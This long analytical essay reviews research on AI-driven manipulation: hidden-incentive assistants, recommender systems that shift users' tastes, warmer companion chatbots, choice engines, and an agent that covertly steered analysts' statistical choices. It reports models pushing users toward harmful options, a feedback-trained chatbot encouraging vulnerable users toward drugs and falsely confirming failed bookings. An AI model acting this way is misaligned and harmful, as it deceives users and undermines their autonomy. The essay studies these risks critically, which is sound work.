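The policy conversations may help explain why more cues did not mean more success. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when the model maligned an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Clumsy scare tactics may put people off, but the model may also have used fear because someone was already resisting. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers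 did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

Another possibility is that much of the influence came from facts and arguments, which changed opinions more than psychological strategies did in the earlier persuasion experiments. The list of eight cues also leaves out selective omission. An assistant that never mentions a rival lender's lower rate would score zero, because it uses no fear, guilt or false urgency.

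This also affects how to read the 8.8%. Under both prompts, the model concealed a goal from every participant it talked to. On the hidden-influence account, that secrecy meets part of the definition of manipulation, whether or not a reply contains a cue. Someone who follows Susser and colleagues could therefore suspect far more manipulation in the covert-goal conversations than the judging model counted. Someone who follows Noggle would want to know what the participants came to believe and feel. The study has no condition in which the model disclosed which side it was on, so it can't show how much the secrecy contributed.

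### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to Lena's, in which someone asks for everyday advice without knowing that the assistant has an incentive. Each of the 1,035 participants chose a topic such as personal finance, health or relationships, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the belief again.

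The researchers assigned each person to one of six versions of the assistant. Four tried to steer the user towards a hidden incentive, which was harmful to the user in two versions and prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, in the other two. The remaining two versions gave balanced advice. Only one version in each pair had details of the user's background, personality and values. At every turn, the steering versions received three randomly drawn tactics, one based on emotion, one on attention and one on social pressure, and could use one or none of them.

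Steering moved beliefs by an average of 5.8 points in the direction of the incentive, compared with 1.4 points for the balanced versions. The average effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but harmful incentives moved people by around ten points, while prosocial ones had almost no effect. Personal details made no significant difference, much as in the political experiments.

Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. However, a ceiling effect may explain some of the extra influence that assistants with harmful incentives had. Most people already agree that they should cope with stress in healthy ways, so an assistant has little room to move them further in that direction and more room to move them toward bad advice. The extra influence still puts users at risk, but it doesn't show that harmful aims make a model better at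 persuading.

The team repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 new participants. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points in either direction, compared with 15.7 in the original study, and the standardised effects were similar (0.17 and 0.15). This makes it less likely that the results are specific to GPT-4o. But with fewer than twenty people per version, the replication is too small to confirm the difference between harmful and prosocial incentives. The 15.8 points also include movement away from the position the incentive favoured, so most of it reflects how much people's ratings vary after any conversation.

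Shen and colleagues also applied existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics to the conversations, but none of the methods' results correlated well with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models did better when asked to predict the change directly from the transcript, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. A safety team could use such predictions to choose conversations for closer inspection, but they are too rough to show how much any one user's beliefs changed.

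### Choosing a product or handling a quarrel

The largest effects come from the smallest of the three studies. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either financial or emotional decisions. The financial decisions were about buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, and clothes from an online shop, and the emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be best and the other three to be harmful. A harmful product might be a probable scam, exceed the stated budget, or look cheap but carry a subscription. A harmful way of coping might be to avoid the problem or to blame oneself.

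Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one had instructions to push a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success, 50 for steering the user to another harmful option and none for the best option. A third had the same instructions and a list of established tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

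In financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option 61% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 60% with the one that also had the tactics, compared with 28% with the neutral assistant. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. Some of these switches were from one harmful option to another, which partly explains why the neutral assistant's figures are not closer to zero. Participants also improved their financial choices less often with the manipulative assistants, in about 5% of cases with either one, compared with 32% with the neutral assistant.

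Sabour and colleagues infer that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, even without expert tactics. The DeepMind policy results also support this claim, but Sabour and colleagues' experiment supports it less firmly than it seems to. The assistant without the list of tactics was still instructed to influence people covertly. It was also given each user's personality scores and told to consider the associated vulnerabilities. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o could manipulate people without a list of tactics, but not what it would have done if it had only stood to earn a commission.

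Most people did not seem to realise they were being manipulated. In the financial group, 87% found the manipulative assistant helpful, and only 13% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. When the assistant had the listed tactics, 29% did, although in groups of 38 people that difference may be due to chance. Suspicion was rarer in the emotional group, at 8% and 10% respectively. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so some participants may have had unstated doubts, but the fact that users find an assistant helpful is still poor evidence that it is honest.

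### Laboratory choices and real ones

Sabour's effects are much larger than Shen's, and the kind of decision may explain some of the difference. Sabour's participants had no settled opinions about an unbranded fitness tracker, and because they worked from a fictional user's requirements, they had no experience of their own to weigh against the assistant's advice. Invented products are necessary for ethical reasons, but they probably make people easier to influence.

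Akbulut and colleagues also isolated participants by not allowing them to leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the organisations asking for donations did not exist, whereas Lena could look up the rival lender's rates or ring her sister. The stakes were small too. Someone who would risk a £1 bonus on a chatbot's advice might be far more careful with a month's salary.

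Other limits of these studies may make the danger look smaller than it is. Each study consisted of a single session, whereas Lena has used her assistant for months and trusts it with her bills. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes subjects. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, but this removed many people with the vulnerabilities a manipulator would look for. The personal data was also much cruder than what months of conversation would reveal, as it was in the political experiments.

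None of the three studies followed up with participants. The effects of political persuasion mostly fade within months, and those of manipulation may fade as well. That would help a voter who has time to reconsider before an election much more than it would help Lena, who could be frightened for one evening and sign a loan that takes three years to repay.

The studies also can't show how common such manipulation is, because in each one the researchers wrote the hidden goal into the prompt themselves. Finding out how many commercial assistants have similar goals would require access to the prompts, training records and conversation logs that companies keep private.

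## How ranking systems and companion chatbots shape values over time

In the manipulation experiments, researchers wrote a prompt telling the chatbot what to promote. A ranking system can influence people without any such instruction. A video app learns from past data which clips keep people watching, and people with certain tastes watch longer than others. If the app can shift its users toward those tastes, it will earn more. Researchers call this change in tastes an induced preference shift.

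### A ten-day example

Suppose Lena opens a video app once a day for ten days, and each time it offers her one clip. She clicks on cookery clips 60% of the time, however often she sees them. She clicks on clips of neighbours quarrelling only 50% of the time at first, but the rate rises by ten percentage points each time she is shown one, until it reaches 90%.

Over ten days, the app gets 6.0 expected clicks from showing cookery (10 × 0.6) and 8.0 from showing quarrels. The expected clicks from quarrels are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the first four days and 0.9 on each of the other six.

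A system that looks one day ahead shows Lena cookery, because cookery gets 0.6 clicks and quarrels get 0.5. The figures are the same the next day, so it shows cookery again. A system that looks ten days ahead shows quarrels throughout. It gets slightly fewer clicks on the first day, and it leaves Lena with a taste for quarrels that she did not have before. Both choices total 1.8 clicks after three days, so a system only has to look four days ahead to favour quarrels.

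As with the eviction stories, nobody at the company has to intend this. The software only needs records showing that people who saw quarrels early on clicked more later.

Limiting the system to planning one day ahead is not a complete safeguard. If engineers show Lena quarrels on two random days to collect data, her click rate for them rises to 70%, and from then on even a system that plans only one day ahead will show her quarrels.

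### Incentives that a training method can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem. A system that predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's incoming data caused by its own output. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents crashes and so alters the traffic data it receives.

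The researchers' main worry was that a training method can hide an incentive until somebody changes the method. In one test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own earlier self. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. The researchers had set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated, and with basic learning methods it mostly didn't. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The program then often cooperated, because the selection step compared results over several rounds. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier and faster.

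An ordinary product test could have a similar effect. If a company runs two short-sighted versions of Lena's app for a month and keeps the one with more clicks, it may keep the one that happened to show more quarrels. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated recommender.

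*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed forecasting how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. The researchers trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. They valued the content those users chose in three ways: by their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The table gives the average total value per simulated user when the researchers had full knowledge of how tastes change.

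| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system won the most engagement with content its users would originally have considered worthless. Penalising shifts in users' tastes largely solved that problem but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company that depends on advertising might well refuse to accept. The researchers deliberately built an environment in which certain tastes made users more predictable, so their result shows that a long-horizon system will exploit such a link, but not how often the link exists on real platforms.

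### Which version of the user should judge?

If Lena ends up loving quarrels, it is unclear whether the app has served her well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In simplified notation, a system's total reward is the sum over all days of R(θ, a), where a is the content it shows, θ is the person's state of mind, and R is how highly someone in that state of mind values that content. The designer has to decide which θ to use.

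Suppose we treat click rates as a measure of value. If we score quarrels by Lena's state of mind on each day, they total 8.0, compared with 6.0 for cookery. If we use her state of mind on the first day, quarrels are worth 0.5 every time and total 5.0, less than cookery. If we use her state of mind at the end, they total 9.0. The standard objective for long-horizon recommenders is the day-by-day score, which counts the rewards of changing her but not her original objection to the change.

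Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about simple cases in which a person can move from one state of mind to another and not return. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change. The same logic applies to Lena's case, since 0.9 is more than 0.6.

However, shortening a system's planning horizon can make matters worse. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces users' trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

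The paper compares eight objectives and finds faults in all of them. A system that judged everything by a person's starting values would have an incentive to keep a conspiracy theorist believing in conspiracies for good. The most cautious objective allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if it did nothing. This would protect Lena from the quarrels, because her original self objects to them. But in many of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

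### Chatbots that learn from approval

Companies can train chatbots on users' ratings much as they train feeds on clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested the possible effects by repeatedly retraining a small Llama model that already had safety training. The retraining used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

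In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few gullible or dependent users gave good ratings to encouragement to act on the urge. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged them to give in, while still giving almost everyone else sensible advice.

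Safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, though they made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in a travel-booking setting, where the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, filtering stopped the lies and the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the retrained model scored no differently from the original.

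The researchers simulated all the users and designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice, so the study can't establish how often this happens in practice. It does show that good average behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because the harm can fall entirely on a group too small to affect the average.

Some evidence from a real product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. However, the update flattered users in general rather than targeting a vulnerable few.

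### What happens when researchers change a feed

The largest early experiments on social media users found that changing their feeds had no detectable political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related experiments that limited reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also found no detectable change in attitudes or polarisation.

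Experiments that switch an algorithm off may miss its influence, however, if that influence persists afterwards. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved attitudes on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. These users were, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not shift users' attitudes back.

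The accounts that people follow may explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Part of the algorithm's influence therefore persists after a person leaves the algorithmic feed, through the accounts they chose to follow. Alternatively, the two groups may have differed from the start, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default.

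Neither switch affected party allegiance or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters. More targeted changes to a feed can affect this hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and for a week the extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the recent trend in affective polarisation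 in the United States.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest and newest of these experiments, followed 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. Together they reduced an index of affective polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations, and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

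Six months of an altered feed did not have a far greater effect than one week. It should have if a feed's influence built up steadily, as it does in Lena's ten days. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, and Stray and colleagues could alter only what people saw on a desktop computer. As in the covert persuasion experiment described earlier, small influences do not seem to add up automatically.

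The two studies also suggest that platforms would lose little by showing less hostile content. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. In the longer study, people spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and about 20 more on X. The gap between 6.0 and 8.0 clicks in Lena's case may therefore exaggerate what a platform gains from promoting quarrels.

These experiments all measured how changing the content people see affects them, but none shows that a platform's algorithm selected content because it would change people, as the long-horizon system in the simulations did.

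### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Companion chatbots may have more influence on what people want, because users can become attached to them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at AISI and Oxford with 2,028 UK adults. A third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots.

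The researchers made five versions of a Llama model, from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity while it wrote. The warmer versions joked, disclosed things about themselves and expressed interest in the relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

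The trial separated liking, the pleasure people take in something, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. Liking for the warm versions faded. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead was 4 points. The trial measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when their conversations ended. This was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month while people's sense that the AI understood them declined. The rise came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect ordinary reluctance to see something end.

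People who had talked to a warm version also expressed 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the chatbot's manner must have caused the difference. This result is better evidence that AI can change people's preferences than the feed experiments offer, because it concerns what people want and not only what they think. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

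Conversations with the warm versions improved people's mood for a while, but after a month the researchers found no gain in emotional health or social connection. People who had discussed personal matters were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

In the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. This pattern appeared in about one more person for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Another 45% came to both like and want the chatbot more, as they might with a new friend. Because the trial fixed the schedule of conversations, it can't show whether anyone would have neglected friends or sleep to talk to the chatbot.

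This complicates the ten-day example, because Lena's click rate for quarrels could climb to 90% while she enjoyed them less and less. An app that records only clicks would count the change as a success.

Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had been getting warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version with the strongest effects. Developers usually train models on ratings from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so they may be selecting for a quality that people will enjoy less after a month.

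### When a changed value is still one's own

Outside influences shape everyone's values, so a value that an app helped form may or may not be the person's own. Philosophers have studied a related problem, adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to the options they have. In Jon Elster's example, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that it doesn't want them. Elster thought such preferences were not autonomous. Others disagree, since it is often sensible to give up on what one can't have. Philosophers worry most about people who grow up under oppressive rules and come to embrace them.

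Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, imagine someone raised in a closed religious community that restricts information and assigns narrow roles. As an adult, this person has the means to leave and acts on their own preferences, but formed them without a fair chance to consider others. Rubel and colleagues conclude that freedom requires more than being able to do what one wants. A feed is a much weaker influence, because Lena can search for cookery whenever she likes, but after months without seeing any, she might not think to search for it.

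A natural test, suggested by Christman's account of authenticity, is whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who wants never to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants to see more. If Bob then says he likes his new interest, his approval shows only that the influence worked. It is more informative to ask whether he would approve of the process that changed him if he understood it and could think about it clearly.

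The same numbers could also result from a welcome change. Suppose content A is pop music and content B is jazz, which Lena finds difficult at first but gradually learns to appreciate. The app again gains two clicks by changing her. If someone explained what it had done, she would probably be grateful, because repeated listening taught her something about the music. But if she learned that the app had shown her quarrels because irritated people keep clicking, she would have reason to distrust her new taste. Engineers can't see this difference in the click data. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal models, where our judgement can reverse when the story changes, even if the mathematics stays the same.

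Even deliberate conditioning can be compatible with personal autonomy. Rubel and colleagues describe a common method apps use to keep people engaged. The app prompts users, gets them to act, rewards them unpredictably and then has them invest something that will draw them back. Duolingo, the language-learning app, sometimes sends lapsed users reminders meant to make them feel guilty. Someone who downloaded it to learn Spanish may be glad of the pressure because it serves a goal they already had.

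In practice, few users know enough about the process to judge it. Nearly three-quarters of the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did not notice that the extension had affected their experience of X. A company could make the test more useful by telling people how a system is likely to change their tastes and asking for their agreement before it does. If they agree beforehand and still approve afterwards, there is little to object to. If their two answers conflict, reflection alone is not enough to decide which should count.

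### Benn and Lazar's structural objection

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar define automated influence as the use of AI to gather and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions that shape their behaviour. They argue that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation are each stronger when they concern the structure of society than when they concern dealings between a company and an individual.

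A single manipulative advertisement or ranked post seldom overpowers anyone, so most individuals have little to complain about. But a company that can slightly change how likely each of a hundred million people is to act in a certain way has great power over what they do collectively. Benn and Lazar conclude that the real problem is legitimacy, because companies have no right to shape social life on this scale.

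The findings about X fit this argument. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is too small for any one user to detect, and users who now follow conservative activists chose to do so. Yet a similar shift across an electorate could affect the result of a close vote, and the platform's owner can change the ranking at any time without asking anyone.

One reply is that the structural objection can't replace the personal one. Suppose an elected public body with full legal authority and an excellent record ran the chatbot therapist that Williams and colleagues simulated. If the chatbot encouraged one vulnerable man to go back to drugs because he would rate the advice highly, he would still have been wronged, and his complaint wouldn't depend on how the other 98% of users were treated. Benn and Lazar could accept this and say that such cases are rare. But the usual tests missed these cases in the simulation,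 which gives us reason to doubt that we would know how rare they are.

Critics can also object that the structural argument depends on the size of the effects. If a new ranking barely changes opinion, as in Stray and colleagues' experiment, the power to choose the ranking may matter less than it seems to. This objection has some force for affective polarisation, which has proved hard to shift, but less for attachment to chatbots, where a month of short conversations changed what people said they wanted.

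## Assistants that filter and frame a person's choices

A feed filters what a person sees, and an AI assistant can also choose what the person buys or signs. People often hand over such choices willingly. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

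### From forty contracts to one

Lena asks her assistant to find her a new phone contract. She has told it almost nothing about what she wants, so it has to infer this. It then searches for contracts, drops most of those it finds, ranks the rest and recommends the top one. Lena may see only three of the forty contracts on the market.

A wrong guess about Lena's goals affects every later step. Suppose the assistant scores each contract out of ten for price and for flexibility, then takes a weighted average. One contract is cheap but ties her in for two years, so it scores 9 for price and 2 for flexibility. Another costs more but can be cancelled any month, so it scores 6 and 9. Lena may soon move abroad and would weight the two equally, which puts the flexible contract ahead by 7.5 to 5.5. But the assistant has records from a year when she was short of money and always bought the cheapest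 option, so it gives price a weight of 0.8, which puts the two-year contract ahead by 7.6 to 6.6. The figures on her screen are all correct, but they don't include the weight.

Michael Schrage argues that an agent perfectly fitted to a person's past preferences can keep them from changing, according to MIT IDE, the university's research group on the digital economy. This is harder to notice when the assistant flatters them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns that an assistant can create a feedback loop by learning a user's outlook and reflecting it back, which strengthens their existing bias.

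An assistant can apply a default when it filters out options. If it treats two years as the normal contract length, it may discard every monthly contract before scoring any. Lena may not see this default, whereas on a web form she would at least see a box that the company had already ticked.

People mostly expect paid placement in the order of the results, where a label can mark it, but it is much harder to spot in the choice of which sellers to search. If the assistant searches only sellers who pay its owner a commission, Lena is never shown a better contract from anyone else, so she can't see a label on it either. Sellers can also try to influence the assistant from outside. The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that agencies already sell businesses help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

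A human broker can make the same mistakes and take the same commissions, but most people consult a broker only every few years, about one kind of purchase. An assistant can filter dozens of choices a week.

### Nudges that learn

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term hypernudge for a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating from feedback. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer the same way until somebody moves the fruit. A banking app, by contrast, can preselect a three-year loan term for a customer, record that she deselects it, try a different default the next evening and keep whichever one she accepts.

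Yeung described feedback in several directions. A person's behaviour changes the choices they see next. The data also goes back to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. Patterns across the population alter what each individual sees, so Lena's screen may change because of what thousands of other customers did last night. Search rankings were one of Yeung's main examples. Users are free to read the fiftieth page of results, but hardly anyone does.

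It is unclear how powerful hypernudges are. Koralus cites a 2022 reanalysis by Maier and colleagues which, after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, found no evidence that ordinary nudges work. Personal details also added little in the persuasion experiments. A hypernudge has one advantage over both because it needs only many attempts and a record of what Lena did, not a theory of what moves her. That should help most with small, frequent choices.

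Koralus's main worry about personalised nudges is accountability. If a health agency puts the same warning on every bottle of lemonade, people can argue about it, but if one person gets the warning and a neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss. In the extreme case, everyone would get a different nudge and the same generic notice that their AI may contain nudges, which Koralus thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

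### Sunstein's choice engines

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote the book that made nudges famous, thinks personalisation can make people freer. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues for "choice engines", AI systems authorised or required by law that would help people overcome missing information and their own biases.

A choice engine could help someone choose between two fridges, for example. The cheap one costs 100 euros less than the efficient one but uses 30 euros more electricity a year, so its owner loses 200 euros over ten years. Sunstein calls such a cost to one's future self an internality. Pollution from the extra electricity is an externality, a cost to other people. The engine could display both costs and list the efficient fridge first. If the buyer is a tenant who will move out in two years and leave the fridge behind, a personalised engine could list the cheap one first instead,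 because it is the better buy for that person.

General nudges can't be limited to the people they are meant to help. Koralus describes research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who had no such problem and disliked the labels. A choice engine could avoid nudging the second group.

Sunstein argues that choice engines would respect autonomy because people could still refuse. Because consumers care about different things, he favors preserving a high degree of freedom of choice, even where people harm their future selves. His position on harm to others is less clear. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) allows that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of externalities, and a requirement would remove the option to refuse.

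He also concedes that self-interested or badly informed designers might use the engines to exploit the biases they are supposed to correct, and that the engines might deceive or manipulate people, so he wants legal safeguards. The 2025 article adds that the engines may have biases of their own, including some that humans have never shown. These concessions are serious because the data that could protect Lena from a bad loan could also help her bank sell her one.

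### The reply from the Cosmos Institute

*Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, objects even to an honest choice engine that works perfectly. Sunstein starts from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek's argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. That argument weakens if an AI knows those circumstances better. *Brave New Nudge* replies that Mill had a second reason for letting people choose. He thought judgement was like a muscle, which people strengthen by making choices and lose by leaving them to others. Hayek thought that much useful knowledge arises only as people try things and live with the results, so no system could collect it in advance.

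A choice engine is meant to steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. In an essay, Cosmos Institute asks who decides what counts as a bias. Lena might order takeaway at ten at night because her self-control has failed, or because she enjoys it and accepts the cost. The engine has to classify the order, and its classification then shapes what she sees, what she gets used to and eventually what she wants. The institute calls this constitutional drift, and the person it happens to feels that they are becoming more sensible.

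The process may also reinforce itself. The better the engine's record, the more reasonable it is to defer to it, and the less practice a person gets at choosing. Someone who has deferred for years to a trustworthy engine is badly placed to notice when its owner starts to exploit them, a danger Sunstein concedes.

The evidence for this loss of skill is weaker than the argument for it. Cosmos Institute cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. The loss is real, but these students were supposed to be learning mathematics, and a version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided it in the same experiment. The essay also cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI while believing it sped them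 up. That result, from tools that are now old, shows that people misjudge what AI does for them, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Neither study tested the ability to weigh up a decision.

Mill's comparison of judgement to muscles also has limits. Danaher's point about lost skills applies here, since people need to exercise their judgement on some choices, but they don't need to do so when choosing a fridge.

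### Koralus's dilemma

Koralus thinks people face a dilemma. If they refuse AI's help, they will be overwhelmed by decisions and fall behind those who accept it, and so lose agency, their power to act effectively. If they accept, they will increasingly act on priorities that someone else built into the system, and so lose autonomy, an outcome Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

Sunstein has long argued that choice architecture is inevitable. Koralus replies that a choice can have a frame without anyone using it to steer people, just as every city has a layout but many old towns grew without a planner. This reply works better for markets and customs than for AI assistants, because somebody has to build an assistant's ranking.

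Koralus proposes that an assistant should behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the important questions and doesn't push an answer. The proposal rests on a theory that a judgement is a person's own, roughly, if they would still hold it after considering the relevant questions, wherever those questions came from. Koralus calls this state erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for "question".

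A food delivery app can disturb a person's choice through framing, without changing the menu. For example, a hungry customer in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after careful thought. A banner then announces the most popular dish in the area. The customer worries about missing out and orders that dish instead, for a reason they would reject after a minute's thought.

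A tutor-like assistant might ask Lena only whether she expects to be in the country in two years. Her answer would correct the 0.8. Koralus doesn't want assistants to question everything, since that would bring back the overload. Koralus thinks quick choices are fine in settings where they tend to match considered ones. The proposal also requires strict privacy, user control over how the assistant works, and a market of competing assistants.

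Questions, like recommendations, can steer people. A life insurer's assistant could ask Lena who would look after her family if she died tomorrow. Koralus accepts this and says that the assistant must itself seek the truth, but a user has no easy way to check that it does. Competition might not help either, because many people want an answer and may leave an assistant that replies with a question for one that answers directly.

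### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Sunstein relies on people being free to refuse a recommendation, so it matters how often they do. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect.

Each analyst worked with the coding agent Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The board was deciding whether to expand or discontinue a subsidised advice service, and would expand it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. To estimate the service's effect, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. Each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points.

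For each analyst and choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the results for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
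|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, whereas an analyst who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. They chose the same option only 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, an effect of 72 percentage points.

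Many of the analysts may have had no view to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But having a prior opinion gave limited protection. In the 38 cases where analysts had already stated a preference, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. One analyst had spent over 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. The agent argued against two parts of it, and the analyst typed "Okay, let use you recomendation".

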